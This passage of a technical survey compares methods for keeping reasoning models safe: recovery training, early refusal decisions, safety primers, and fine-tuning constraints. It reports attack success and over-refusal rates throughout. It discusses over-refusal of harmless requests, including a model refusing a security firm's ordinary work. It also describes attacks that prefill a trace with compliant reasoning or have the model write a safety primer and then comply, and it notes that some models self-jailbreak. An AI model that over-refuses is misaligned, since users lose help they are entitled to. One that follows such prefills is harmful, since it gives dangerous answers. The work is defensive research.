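| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

Inserting two hundred words of weaker reasoning halved the 32B model's share of safe answers. Inserting the 32B model's own reasoning hardly changed the share, so the insertion itself didn't cause the drop. Qwen3-4B became less safe even when given the 32B model's reasoning, which was worse than Qwen3-4B's own.

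The researchers' remedy, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning to train models to overcome such a start. For requests with inserted reasoning, it works as follows.

1. Insert 500 words of flawed reasoning at the start of the trace. For a harmful request, this reasoning leans toward complying. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, it leans toward refusing.
2. Let the model write 16 continuations, each with the rest of the trace and a final answer.
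3. Score each final answer. A safe answer to a harmful request earns a high reward, and so does a helpful answer to a harmless one. The reasoning itself earns nothing.
4. Compute each continuation's advantage, A = (R − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation), where R is its own reward. Training makes the tokens of continuations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The inserted words don't count.

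If 4 of the 16 continuations recover and earn a reward of 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each recovery then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, the program discards the request because the rewards are all the same. The model must therefore sometimes recover on its own before RECAP can strengthen the behavior. Training on recovery examples doesn't require this, because the examples supply the refusal.

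The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems. About half of the requests get inserted reasoning, and the math problems get none. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the table compares this training with the same reinforcement learning without insertions.

| Measure | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
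| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT with inserted reasoning, safe answers | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces most of the safety improvement on plain harmful requests. RECAP's added benefit is clearest when reasoning is inserted, but it also extends to disguised requests without inserted reasoning. RECAP also avoids the over-refusal that ordinary reinforcement learning caused in this model, probably because half of the flawed reasoning trained the model to overcome excessive caution.

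Supervised training for recovery did less well in the same setting. The researchers compared RECAP with Backtracking, which teaches a model to write a special reset token and start over when its output goes wrong. With inserted reasoning, the Backtracking model gave safe answers 67.5% of the time, a lower rate than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Every length of inserted reasoning the researchers tried, from 100 to 700 words, gave safer models than ordinary reinforcement learning. Safety generally improved up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined. The researchers suspect that the model then relies too much on the inserted text. This decline makes it harder, at least with this method, to train recovery for traces of several thousand tokens.

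Training worked best when only some of the prompts had reasoning inserted. When every harmful request came with flawed reasoning, the model didn't learn to start a safe trace by itself. The inserted reasoning also had to be flawed. Inserting safe reasoning gave worse results than inserting nothing, because the model could earn the reward just by following it.

In the main test, the researchers inserted only 200 words of flawed reasoning, less than the model practiced on, so the results don't show how far recovery extends. Two harder tests are more informative. In one, they inserted the flawed reasoning, let the model respond, told it to start over and inserted the reasoning again. After three rounds, 97.4% of the RECAP model's answers were safe, compared with 69.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, they replaced the whole trace with flawed reasoning, so the model had to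 write its answer immediately. The RECAP model answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the ordinarily trained model.

Recovery in the trace often comes late. After researchers inserted flawed reasoning, the RECAP model first questioned its reasoning in the first quarter of its continuation in 31% of cases, and in the last quarter in 12%. A method that moves the refusal decision to the start of the trace is meant to avoid this delay.

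### Rewarding safe reasoning as well as safe answers

*SAVeR²* extends safety training along the trace without inserting flawed reasoning. After a supervised warm-up on 100 prompts, it uses reinforcement learning with four rewards, each scored by a language model. The model is rewarded for assessing in the trace whether the request is safe, keeping both the trace and the answer free of harmful content, giving an answer that agrees with the assessment, and offering something useful besides a refusal.

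Rewarding the trace greatly improves its safety reasoning. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with this method and with reinforcement learning that used a single safety reward, then compared the results on a benchmark that grades reasoning and answers separately. Nearly 99% of final answers were safe in both cases, but 77.9% of the traces passed the safety-reasoning check with the four rewards, compared with 27.3% with the single reward. A safe answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning before it was correct about the danger.

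This may explain why, on safety data, the training changed token probabilities well past the opening, as the per-token KL divergence mentioned earlier shows. The low divergence on general data fits another part of the method, which protects reasoning ability. If g_s is the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning tasks, training replaces g_s with

g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] × g_r

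When the two gradients agree, the dot product g_s · g_r is positive and the formula leaves the safety gradient unchanged. When they conflict, the formula removes the part of the safety gradient that would harm reasoning. This is guaranteed to protect reasoning only for very small steps, but in practice the model's average score on math, coding and knowledge tests fell just slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%.

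The method also works on the full DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, where the share of traces that passed the check rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. But it also increases over-refusal. On three sets of harmless requests, the original distilled model refused 4.7% on average. The trained one refused 22.3% with extra training on harmless requests and 47.7% without it.

### Fine-tuning a reasoning model that can recover

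The main experiments on RECAP and SAVeR² test the trained models with harmful requests, disguised requests and, for RECAP, inserted reasoning, but don't fine-tune them further. The tests on models with changed weights come from Qi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, and nearly all use chat models. The exception uses Qwen-3-8B, which can write reasoning traces, but fine-tunes it on harmless data.

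Training on harmful reasoning traces would probably weaken RECAP's effect in the same way that training on harmful answers weakened the effect of the recovery examples, by teaching the model to continue harmful reasoning that RECAP taught it to abandon. Training on harmful answers without traces would conflict less directly with RECAP, though it can still change how a model reasons.

RECAP could still make first-token constraints more useful if a provider applies them at the start of the final answer. How well a constraint works there depends on how often the reference model refuses after a compliant trace. The test that replaced the whole trace measures nearly that, and it found a large difference, between 70.3% and 98.1%. If fine-tuning changed only the traces, and the constraint kept the opening of the answer close to that of a RECAP-trained reference model, most answers might remain refusals.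 However, the inserted traces came from another model, and the fine-tuned model's own traces could be more persuasive.

A constraint on the start of the trace would suit RECAP less well, because many of the model's recoveries come much later, where the constraint wouldn't protect them.

An experiment could test both predictions by fine-tuning a RECAP model and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same harmful traces. Each model would be fine-tuned separately with no constraint, with a constraint at the start of the trace, and with a constraint at the start of the answer. The experiment should measure safety every few steps, with and without inserted reasoning, because the results from Gemma suggest that recovery can disappear within the first 50 steps.

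## Moving the refusal decision to the start of the trace

Recovery training teaches a reasoning model to stop complying after it has started. Another approach is to make the model decide whether to refuse before its trace begins, or within the trace's first few words. Its refusals and harmful outputs would then diverge at the first tokens, as a chat model's do, so a constraint on those tokens could protect the decision to refuse. The drawback is that the model must decide before it has reasoned about the request.

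### Refusing before any reasoning

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, published in March 2026, compares three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning off, the models complied with far fewer harmful requests but also solved far fewer competition problems. The researchers designed a training method, PreSafe, to make a model refuse harmful requests as it does with reasoning off and solve problems as it does with reasoning on. The table gives attack success rates on two safety benchmarks and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

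| Model | Reasoning | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-7B | on | 70.9% | 79.6% | 50.0% |
| | off | 3.1% | 24.8% | 19.3% |
| | on, after PreSafe | 3.4% | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | on | 32.3% | 71.1% | 40.0% |
| | off | 3.6% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| | on, after PreSafe | 0.0% | 20.8% | 47.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | on | 53.7% | 66.8% | 56.7% |
| | off | 0.5% | 14.5% | 21.1% |
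| | on, after PreSafe | 0.1% | 1.8% | 49.3% |

For these three models, the trace clearly causes most of the loss in safety, but the researchers' conclusion that safety degrades only when reasoning is on is too strong. Without a trace, the models still complied with 14.5% to 27.0% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The researchers also compared two modes of the same model, so they can't tell whether reasoning training had already weakened refusals in both. The pattern doesn't hold for every reasoning model either, since Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B refuses more when it thinks first.

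PreSafe training works as follows.

1. Give a set of requests to a safer teacher and record which ones it refuses. The teacher can be the same model with reasoning off, as in the table.
2. Train a small text classifier to predict the teacher's refusals, then use it to assign every training request a refusal probability.
3. Average the reasoning model's last-layer hidden states over the request, and add a linear layer that predicts the refusal probability from this average. The prediction error also adjusts the model's own weights, so the model learns to represent the decision before it writes anything.
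4. At the same time, fine-tune the model on example responses. Harmful requests get a direct refusal with no trace, and harmless ones get a trace and a correct answer.

The total loss is the ordinary loss on the example responses plus 0.5 times the prediction error from step 3. The training data contain about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. The researchers discard the classifier and the linear layer after training, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

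An experiment on the 7B model, with a different judge and a different mix of teachers, shows what step 3 contributes. The original attack success rates were 66.0% on StrongREJECT and 64.4% on WildJailbreak. Training without step 3 lowered them to 11.2% and 53.6%, and the full method lowered them to 5.4% and 18.8%. Examples of direct refusals are nearly enough for plain requests, but disguised requests also require step 3's change to the hidden states.

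The researchers also tried training the model to match the next-token probabilities of its reasoning-off mode, but this helped much less. A first-token constraint only has to preserve a decision the model already makes, which is easier. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that matching output probabilities can miss what happens in the hidden states.

All the attacks in these tests change the request, and none prefills the start of the trace. A PreSafe model would probably be vulnerable to prefilling, because a trace that already begins with "Okay, so" is past the point where the model learned to refuse. Its training may make this worse, because every trace in the training examples leads to a helpful answer and the model gets no practice at refusing once it has started to reason.

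### A safety primer at the start of the trace

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) keep the trace and change how it starts. They train the model to begin its trace on harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first", which they count as eight tokens. The loss covers only this primer, so the model is free to continue as it would. Training took 100 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 20 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, less than five minutes each.

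For the Llama model, attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 0.0%. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, the success rate fell from 95.0% to 26.3%. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 90.4% to 84.0%, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.4% to 48.0%.

The primer helped less against prefilling. Jeung and colleagues started the trace with "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user" instead of the primer. Attack success fell from 18.1% to 8.6% for the Llama model and only from 26.2% to 18.6% for the Qwen model.

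Other groups have had mixed results with the method, which seems sensitive to how it is applied. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 10.4% in the original test and from 66.0% to 25.6% in the PreSafe researchers' test. But Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, measured 63.6% before the training and 64.9% after. They trained with LoRA on only two attention weight matrices in each layer, which may have been too little to teach the primer in such a short run.

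The Llama model sometimes repeats the primer later in its trace, although its training only included the primer at the start. Jeung and colleagues counted an average of 0.22 primers per response on MATH-500, 1.71 on StrongREJECT and more than 8 under PAIR. The repetitions might interrupt a trace that is moving toward compliance. The counts alone don't show this, because a model could write the phrase eight times and still comply.

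### Training on the model's own reasoning

The primer leaves the reasoning after it untrained. Lee and colleagues instead train the model on whole traces that it generates itself. Their method, ThinkSafe, adds an instruction to each harmful request stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse it. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the remaining traces and refusals without the instruction. For harmless requests, it trains on its ordinary responses. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-4B's share of harmful responses on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6%, and the model's average reasoning score rose slightly.

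ThinkSafe's results suggest that the reasoning in a refusal is useful training data. Lee and colleagues retrained the models on refusals without the reasoning traces. They scored each model by averaging three harmfulness rates and its over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Without the traces, the score worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the Llama-8B model. It improved slightly for Qwen3-0.6B, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

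This result fits poorly with that of PreSafe, which also teaches models to refuse without a reasoning trace. The two results are compatible if PreSafe's hidden-state training makes up for the missing reasoning. In support of this explanation, PreSafe also did badly on disguised requests without that training.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use a similar instruction but don't collect a fixed set of examples. In their method, OPSA, the model in training writes a response y to request x. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the same text with a safety instruction c added before the request. Training then minimizes the divergence between their predictions at every token:

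L(θ) = E[ Σₜ D( P_teacher(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

D is the per-token KL divergence, and the main experiments average it with the divergence in the opposite direction. For harmful requests, the instruction tells the teacher that its "only allowed action is to refuse", and for harmless ones it tells the teacher to help and not refuse. Like constrained fine-tuning, OPSA compares the model with a frozen copy at each position, but it trains the model to behave like a copy that has been told to be safe.

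OPSA depends on a good instruction. Fu and colleagues tried 30 candidates on the frozen model and measured how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. The best candidate did so for 77.5% of harmful requests with Qwen3-0.6B, but only 54.3% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In tests with three models and three instructions, a more effective instruction always produced a safer model after training. OPSA therefore brings out an ability to refuse that the model already has, and Fu and colleagues expect it to help less when earlier training has overwritten that ability.

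They also measured where in a response the instruction matters, using 500 responses that Qwen3-0.6B wrote to harmful requests. The divergence between the teacher and the original model peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30, probably because the teacher has to continue the original model's text. Once that text has begun to comply, even a teacher instructed to refuse mostly continues to comply. OPSA then has little to correct at later positions, so it mainly trains the opening.

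It isn't clear whether this opening belongs to the trace or the answer, because the paper's appendix counts positions from the first token of the response but doesn't specify whether reasoning was on. With reasoning on, a Qwen3 model starts its response with the trace, so the peak would be there. But the tokens with the largest divergence include "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here", which usually open an answer. If reasoning was off, the curve describes a chat model's output and can't show where a correction occurs within a trace.

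Fu and colleagues ran a prefilling test that gives clearer evidence about the trace because they inserted the text inside it. They used the same sentence about clear instructions that Jeung and colleagues used, and a classifier judged only the final answer. The table shows results from this test and others for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Fu and colleagues retrained ThinkSafe with full fine-tuning, which made it a stronger baseline than the original LoRA version.

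| Measure | Original | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling in the trace, attack success | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| PAIR, attack success | 44.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks, attack success | 57.0% | 10.8% | 20.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful responses | 70.8% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful responses | 50.0% | 7.9% | 12.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | 0.5% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
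| Average reasoning score | 73.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

With OPSA, the prefilling attack almost never succeeds, so the model can refuse even after its trace has started with a promise to help. That promise is about 11 tokens long, which is more than the five that constrained fine-tuning tightly restricts but far shorter than the passages in the recovery tests. For this model, OPSA does worse than ThinkSafe against human-written jailbreaks, PAIR and disguised requests, so its advantage is strongest against attacks that target the opening. Across all five models in the study, OPSA had better average scores for both safety and reasoning.

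The extra computing time may be large. Lee and colleagues tested a related form of self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B. It took 37.2 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe, and its safety score was only slightly better, at 28.9% versus 29.7% (lower is better). They used LoRA and a different instruction, which might explain their smaller benefit.

### Writing the decision down

The methods so far leave the refusal decision implicit in hidden states or in the wording of the trace. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to state it. Before each reply, the model writes one line about the user's intent and a second line with the label COMPLY or REFUSE. The training uses reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker works up to a harmful request over several turns. The reward for the last turn is 1 if the label correctly reflects whether the conversation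 is harmful or benign and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

The average share of safe replies across five sets of such conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Several experiments show that the label influences the reply. Ma and colleagues inserted a label and let the model write only the reply. With REFUSE, even models that had seen the format only in their prompt always replied safely. With COMPLY, those models often gave harmful replies, but models trained on the format mostly stayed safe. Training therefore changed the replies as well as the choice of label. When they removed the decision line before training the Llama model, it was less safe than the original model under human-written attacks.

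In Qwen3-8B, the two lines come after the reasoning trace. ShallowDefend therefore places the decision at the start of the answer, when the trace may already have determined the outcome. The model still scored high on safety, perhaps because the training also covers the trace. But it is only weakly protected after the decision. When Ma and colleagues inserted a REFUSE label followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply, training made the Llama model much more resistant to the attack, but Qwen3-8B only slightly more.

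### Over-refusal and lost deliberation

Ri and colleagues tested nine existing safety methods on the four reasoning models from their timing experiments. They used the same requests as before, including harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. The two methods relevant here are ThinkSafe and a version of SAFEPATH that inserts the primer without training.

| Model | Measure | Original | Primer inserted | ThinkSafe |
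|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Attack success | 86.9% | 68.2% | 30.9% |
| | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 13.5% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Attack success | 47.3% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 38.5% | 71.9% | 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Attack success | 26.5% | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 44.9% | 48.8% | 52.3% |

In every case, the model complied with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. The primer worked worst on Phi-4-Reasoning, where over-refusal rose by 33 points and attack success fell by only 15. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it lowered attack success from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%.

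Other training methods could have the opposite effect. STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from a stronger model, lowered over-refusal in GPT-OSS-20B from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%. Ri and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

How much over-refusal rises depends heavily on which harmless requests a study uses. Lee and colleagues found that ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal on XSTest only from 0.4% to 1.2%, compared with the rise from 6.0% to 44.6% in Ri and colleagues' test. The two groups trained their own versions of ThinkSafe, but the harder requests in Ri and colleagues' test probably explain much of the difference.

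PreSafe's test was even easier, using 500 Alpaca instructions, most of which don't resemble harmful requests. The trained models refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of them. Refusals rose in four of the six models and fell in the two Qwen3 models, which had refused an unusually large share before training. These rates are high for everyday instructions, and they don't show how PreSafe handles requests that merely sound dangerous.

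Ri and colleagues also repeated their counts of all changes in a trace's leaning and of the meaningful changes, which significantly shift the chance of refusal. Inserting the primer reduced both counts in all four models.

| Model | Changes per trace: original | Changes per trace: with primer | Meaningful changes: original | Meaningful changes: with primer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
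| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

ThinkSafe also reduced both kinds of change on average, while keeping the early refusal signal in the hidden states readable. A readable early signal and few later reversals are good for a first-token constraint because the model is less likely to abandon the protected decision.

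The drop in changes of course is concerning mainly because over-refusal also rises, which suggests that the models lose some of the reasoning that could have cleared a harmless request. Fewer changes alone are not necessarily a loss, since most of them had no effect on the answer in the original models, and a model that judges correctly at once has no reason to change course.

### Ambiguous requests

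A reasoning trace gives the model more computation to work out what a request means, but no new facts about the user. The extra computation is unnecessary for a plain request to build a bomb, but it could matter a good deal for a long role-play that hides a harmful question, or an innocent question full of alarming words. GPT-OSS-20B decides only gradually whether to refuse borderline requests, so an early decision would cut off much of the process that currently determines its answer.

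In three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, thinking led the model to answer more harmless requests but also more harmful ones. Deciding early whether to refuse would avoid the extra answers to harmful requests but lose the extra answers to harmless ones. That tradeoff is reasonable for a model whose reasoning leads it to comply with harmful requests, but poor for one whose reasoning is sound.

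ShallowDefend is a compromise in which the model writes a short assessment before deciding whether to refuse. When Ma and colleagues removed the assessment and kept the decision, safety declined a little and over-refusal rose, which suggests that even a one-line assessment helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence is mixed, though, because they also report that the model refused less overall without the assessment.

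A model could also refuse obvious cases immediately and reason about unclear requests before deciding. PreSafe's classifier already produces a probability, so a trainer could use it to identify uncertain requests and teach the model to reason about them first. Some of those training examples would have to end in a refusal, or the model would learn to comply whenever it starts a trace. RECAP could train this, because it rewards both refusing and helping after a misleading start.

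### Protecting an early decision during fine-tuning

Nobody appears to have tested PreSafe, SAFEPATH, ThinkSafe, OPSA or ShallowDefend after harmful fine-tuning, or combined any of them with a first-token constraint. The published experiments measure resistance to harmful requests, jailbreaks and inserted text. Good results on those tests don't guarantee resistance to harmful fine-tuning, because a primer that takes 20 training steps to add might take as few to remove.

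PreSafe looks like the most natural method to combine with a constraint, because its refusals and traces start with different tokens. Suppose the trained model starts a trace with "Okay" on 2% of harmful requests and refuses immediately on the rest. A harmful training trace then begins with an unlikely token, which is the case constrained fine-tuning was designed for. On harmless requests, the model already starts a trace nearly every time, so the constraint would hardly slow ordinary learning at that token.

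A provider would need to constrain the first token most tightly, whereas the published settings constrain it less (β = 0.5) than the next four (β = 2). If fine-tuning raises the probability of "Okay" from 2% to 50%, the token keeps 33% of its normal training weight at β = 0.5 but only 0.3% at β = 2. The tight setting at positions 2 to 5 adds little, because once the model has written "Okay", the words that follow probably already have a high probability.

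With SAFEPATH, the same constraint would discourage harmful traces that omit the primer. An attacker could get around this by starting every harmful trace with the primer, "Let's think about safety first". The reference model already gives those tokens a high probability on harmful requests, so the constraint would have little effect, and the model would learn to write the primer and then comply. A similar attack works on chat models. Kazdan and colleagues trained them to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway.

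Under ShallowDefend, the provider would constrain the start of the answer. If a customer's harmful examples begin directly with the answer, the constraint would make it harder to train the model to drop the line about intent, and the model would still write its assessment and label. An attacker who knows the format could copy it, but would have to train the model to write COMPLY where the reference model gives REFUSE a much higher probability. The label follows an assessment of variable length, so the provider would have to find the label in each example to constrain it, rather than use a fixed position.

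A constraint would also preserve the model's mistakes. If an early decision makes a model refuse legitimate questions about computer security, a security company's training examples would begin with tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. The constraint would slow learning from those examples just as it does from harmful ones, and the model would keep refusing the company's ordinary work.

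## Constraining safety words or internal activations instead of positions

Some defenses protect particular words or hidden states during fine-tuning, so the provider doesn't need to know at which token a model decides whether to refuse. That should suit reasoning models, which can decide at any point in the trace. PACT protects about 50 words, the Safety-Direction Penalty limits changes to hidden states in chosen layers, and Safety Anchor constrains the hidden state from which the model begins its response to a harmful request.

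### Finding and protecting safety words

Wang and colleagues developed PACT, which finds the words worth protecting, as an alternative to a plain KL penalty.

1. Let the safety-trained model respond to harmful requests from WildJailbreak.
2. At each position of each response, have the safety-trained model and its base model predict the next token. For every token v in the vocabulary, subtract the base model's probability from the safety-trained model's.
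3. Average these differences over all positions and responses to get a score d(v).
4. Keep the 50 tokens with the highest scores.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 50 tokens matter by changing the tokens' raw scores in the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which had an attack success rate of 33.5% on JailbreakBench. Adding 5 to each score, which multiplies a token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 148, lowered the rate to 0.5%. Banning the tokens raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect.

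The boost shows that these words can produce safe responses, much as prefilling "I cannot" does. However, a boost that large at every step might also produce broken text, which a judge would count as safe. The ban is weaker evidence that safety depends on these words, because the base model's rate of safe responses fell only from 66.5% to 58.5% without the 50 tokens.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

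L = L_task + 3 × average over t of Σᵥ qₜ(v) × log( qₜ(v) / P_θ(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The sum covers only the 50 safety tokens, and the average covers every position in the response. The target qₜ(v) is the reference model's probability for v multiplied by d(v), rescaled so that the 50 values add up to 1. The weights make the target stricter than the reference model. If the reference model's probabilities for "I" and "or" are in a ratio of 60 to 40, and "I" has three times the weight of "or", the ratio in the target is 82 to 18.

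As a correction for harmful training answers, PACT mixes in the reference model's predictions without the prompt. Their share is

c = σ(I_θ − I_no-prompt)

where I is the fraction of the 50 tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A low I means that the model concentrates on a few safety words. Since both values lie between 0 and 1, c always stays between about 27% and 73%, so the correction never switches off on harmless examples or takes over completely on harmful ones.

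This part of PACT does depend on position. The correction has full strength for a set number of tokens and then fades, because Wang and colleagues expect refusals to appear within the first 5 to 10 tokens. Someone training on reasoning traces would probably want to remove the fade. In a news classification test, removing it lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 13.5% to 10.5% and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points.

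### Results on chat models

In Wang and colleagues' test on math problems with 10% harmful examples, PACT protected all four chat models much better than constrained fine-tuning did, with little loss of accuracy.

| Model | Attack success on HarmBench: ordinary | Constrained | PACT | Math accuracy: ordinary | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
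| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 79.8% |

The choice of words explains only part of the drop in attack success. On the news task, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered it only to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Most of the remaining drop came from the predictions made without the prompt.

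*Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) also regularizes safety tokens during fine-tuning, and reports that this preserved Llama-2's safety on a harmful dataset.

### The same words in a reasoning trace

PACT's word list fits reasoning traces poorly. "I" and "'m" usually begin an apology when a chat model responds to a harmful request, but in a trace they often introduce the task. In the identity theft example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, the opening that most reliably led to compliance began with "Okay, so I'm". Keeping "I" and "'m" likely there wouldn't protect a refusal and could even favor the more dangerous opening.

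A provider could compute a new list for each reasoning model, as Wang and colleagues did for each chat model. But a base model doesn't normally write traces, so comparing the two models would probably also pick up words that are common in all reasoning, such as "Okay". Comparing traces that end in refusal with traces that end in compliance should separate the safety words better.

Even a better list may miss many refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found that searching for stock refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals. If a model words its refusals in many ways, a list of 50 tokens covers fewer of them.

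### How harmless reasoning data weakened two models

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* tries to reduce how much safety a chat model loses when it learns to reason from harmless data. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 math, coding and reasoning problems with traces, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with their penalty. GPT-4o-mini judged the final answers to HEx-PHI requests without seeing the traces. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

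| Measure | 3B: before | 3B: ordinary | 3B: with penalty | 7B: before | 7B: ordinary | 7B: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| SafetyBench, accuracy | 69.1% | 57.9% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| GPQA, accuracy | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
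| AIME 2025, accuracy | 0.4% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 7.5% | 9.6% |

After ordinary training, nearly all the harmful responses included a reasoning trace. The original models never wrote a trace on these requests, but the trained 3B model wrote one 46% of the time and the trained 7B model 60% of the time. In both trained models, about 40% of the responses with a trace were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of those without. Of the harmful responses with a trace, two thirds mentioned safety or ethics in the trace, and over 90% presented the answer as help for the user. This resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach described.

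The researchers conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer act on it. They trained one probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and another to predict whether the model would refuse. The harm probe was still about 98% accurate after the models' training, but the refusal probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

Both results need some care. The harmless requests were everyday instructions from Alpaca, so a probe could separate them from HEx-PHI by topic alone. The refusal probe had little room to improve on always guessing "refuse", which was right about 91% of the time for the original 3B model and 86% for the 7B model. Its failure after training would be expected if the decision had moved from the end of the prompt into the trace, which the probe didn't cover.

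### A penalty on one direction in the hidden states

The Safety-Direction Penalty first finds a direction that separates refusal from compliance.

1. Pair each of 520 harmful requests with a fixed refusal and with a compliant answer.
2. Run both conversations through the original model and record the hidden state at the last token, in every layer.
3. For each layer ℓ, subtract the average state after compliance from the average state after refusal, and scale the result to length 1. Call it S_ℓ.

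Training then penalizes movement along this direction in a chosen set of layers M:

d_ℓ = (h_θ,ℓ − h_ref,ℓ) · S_ℓ

L = L_task + 0.5 × (1/|M|) × Σ d_ℓ², summed over the layers in M

Here h_θ,ℓ is the layer-ℓ state of the model being trained, and h_ref,ℓ is the layer-ℓ state of the frozen original on the same training example. States can move freely in every other direction, and the 7B model's states have 3,584 dimensions. As defined, d_ℓ uses only the last token of the text, so the penalty affects the thousands of trace tokens only through shared weights.

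To choose the layers, the researchers looked for those where ordinary training had changed states more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry, and computed

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful requests) / (1 − CKA on harmless requests)

In the 7B model, the ratio peaked in layers 15 to 19, and penalizing those five layers was enough to reduce harmful answers to 11.3%. Extending the penalty to layers with a ratio below 1 raised the rate to 19.3%. In the 3B model, the ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26, but penalizing those layers left 18.7% of answers harmful. The states stopped moving there but still moved about as much as before in later layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32, where the ratio was above 1, lowered the rate to 10.0%.

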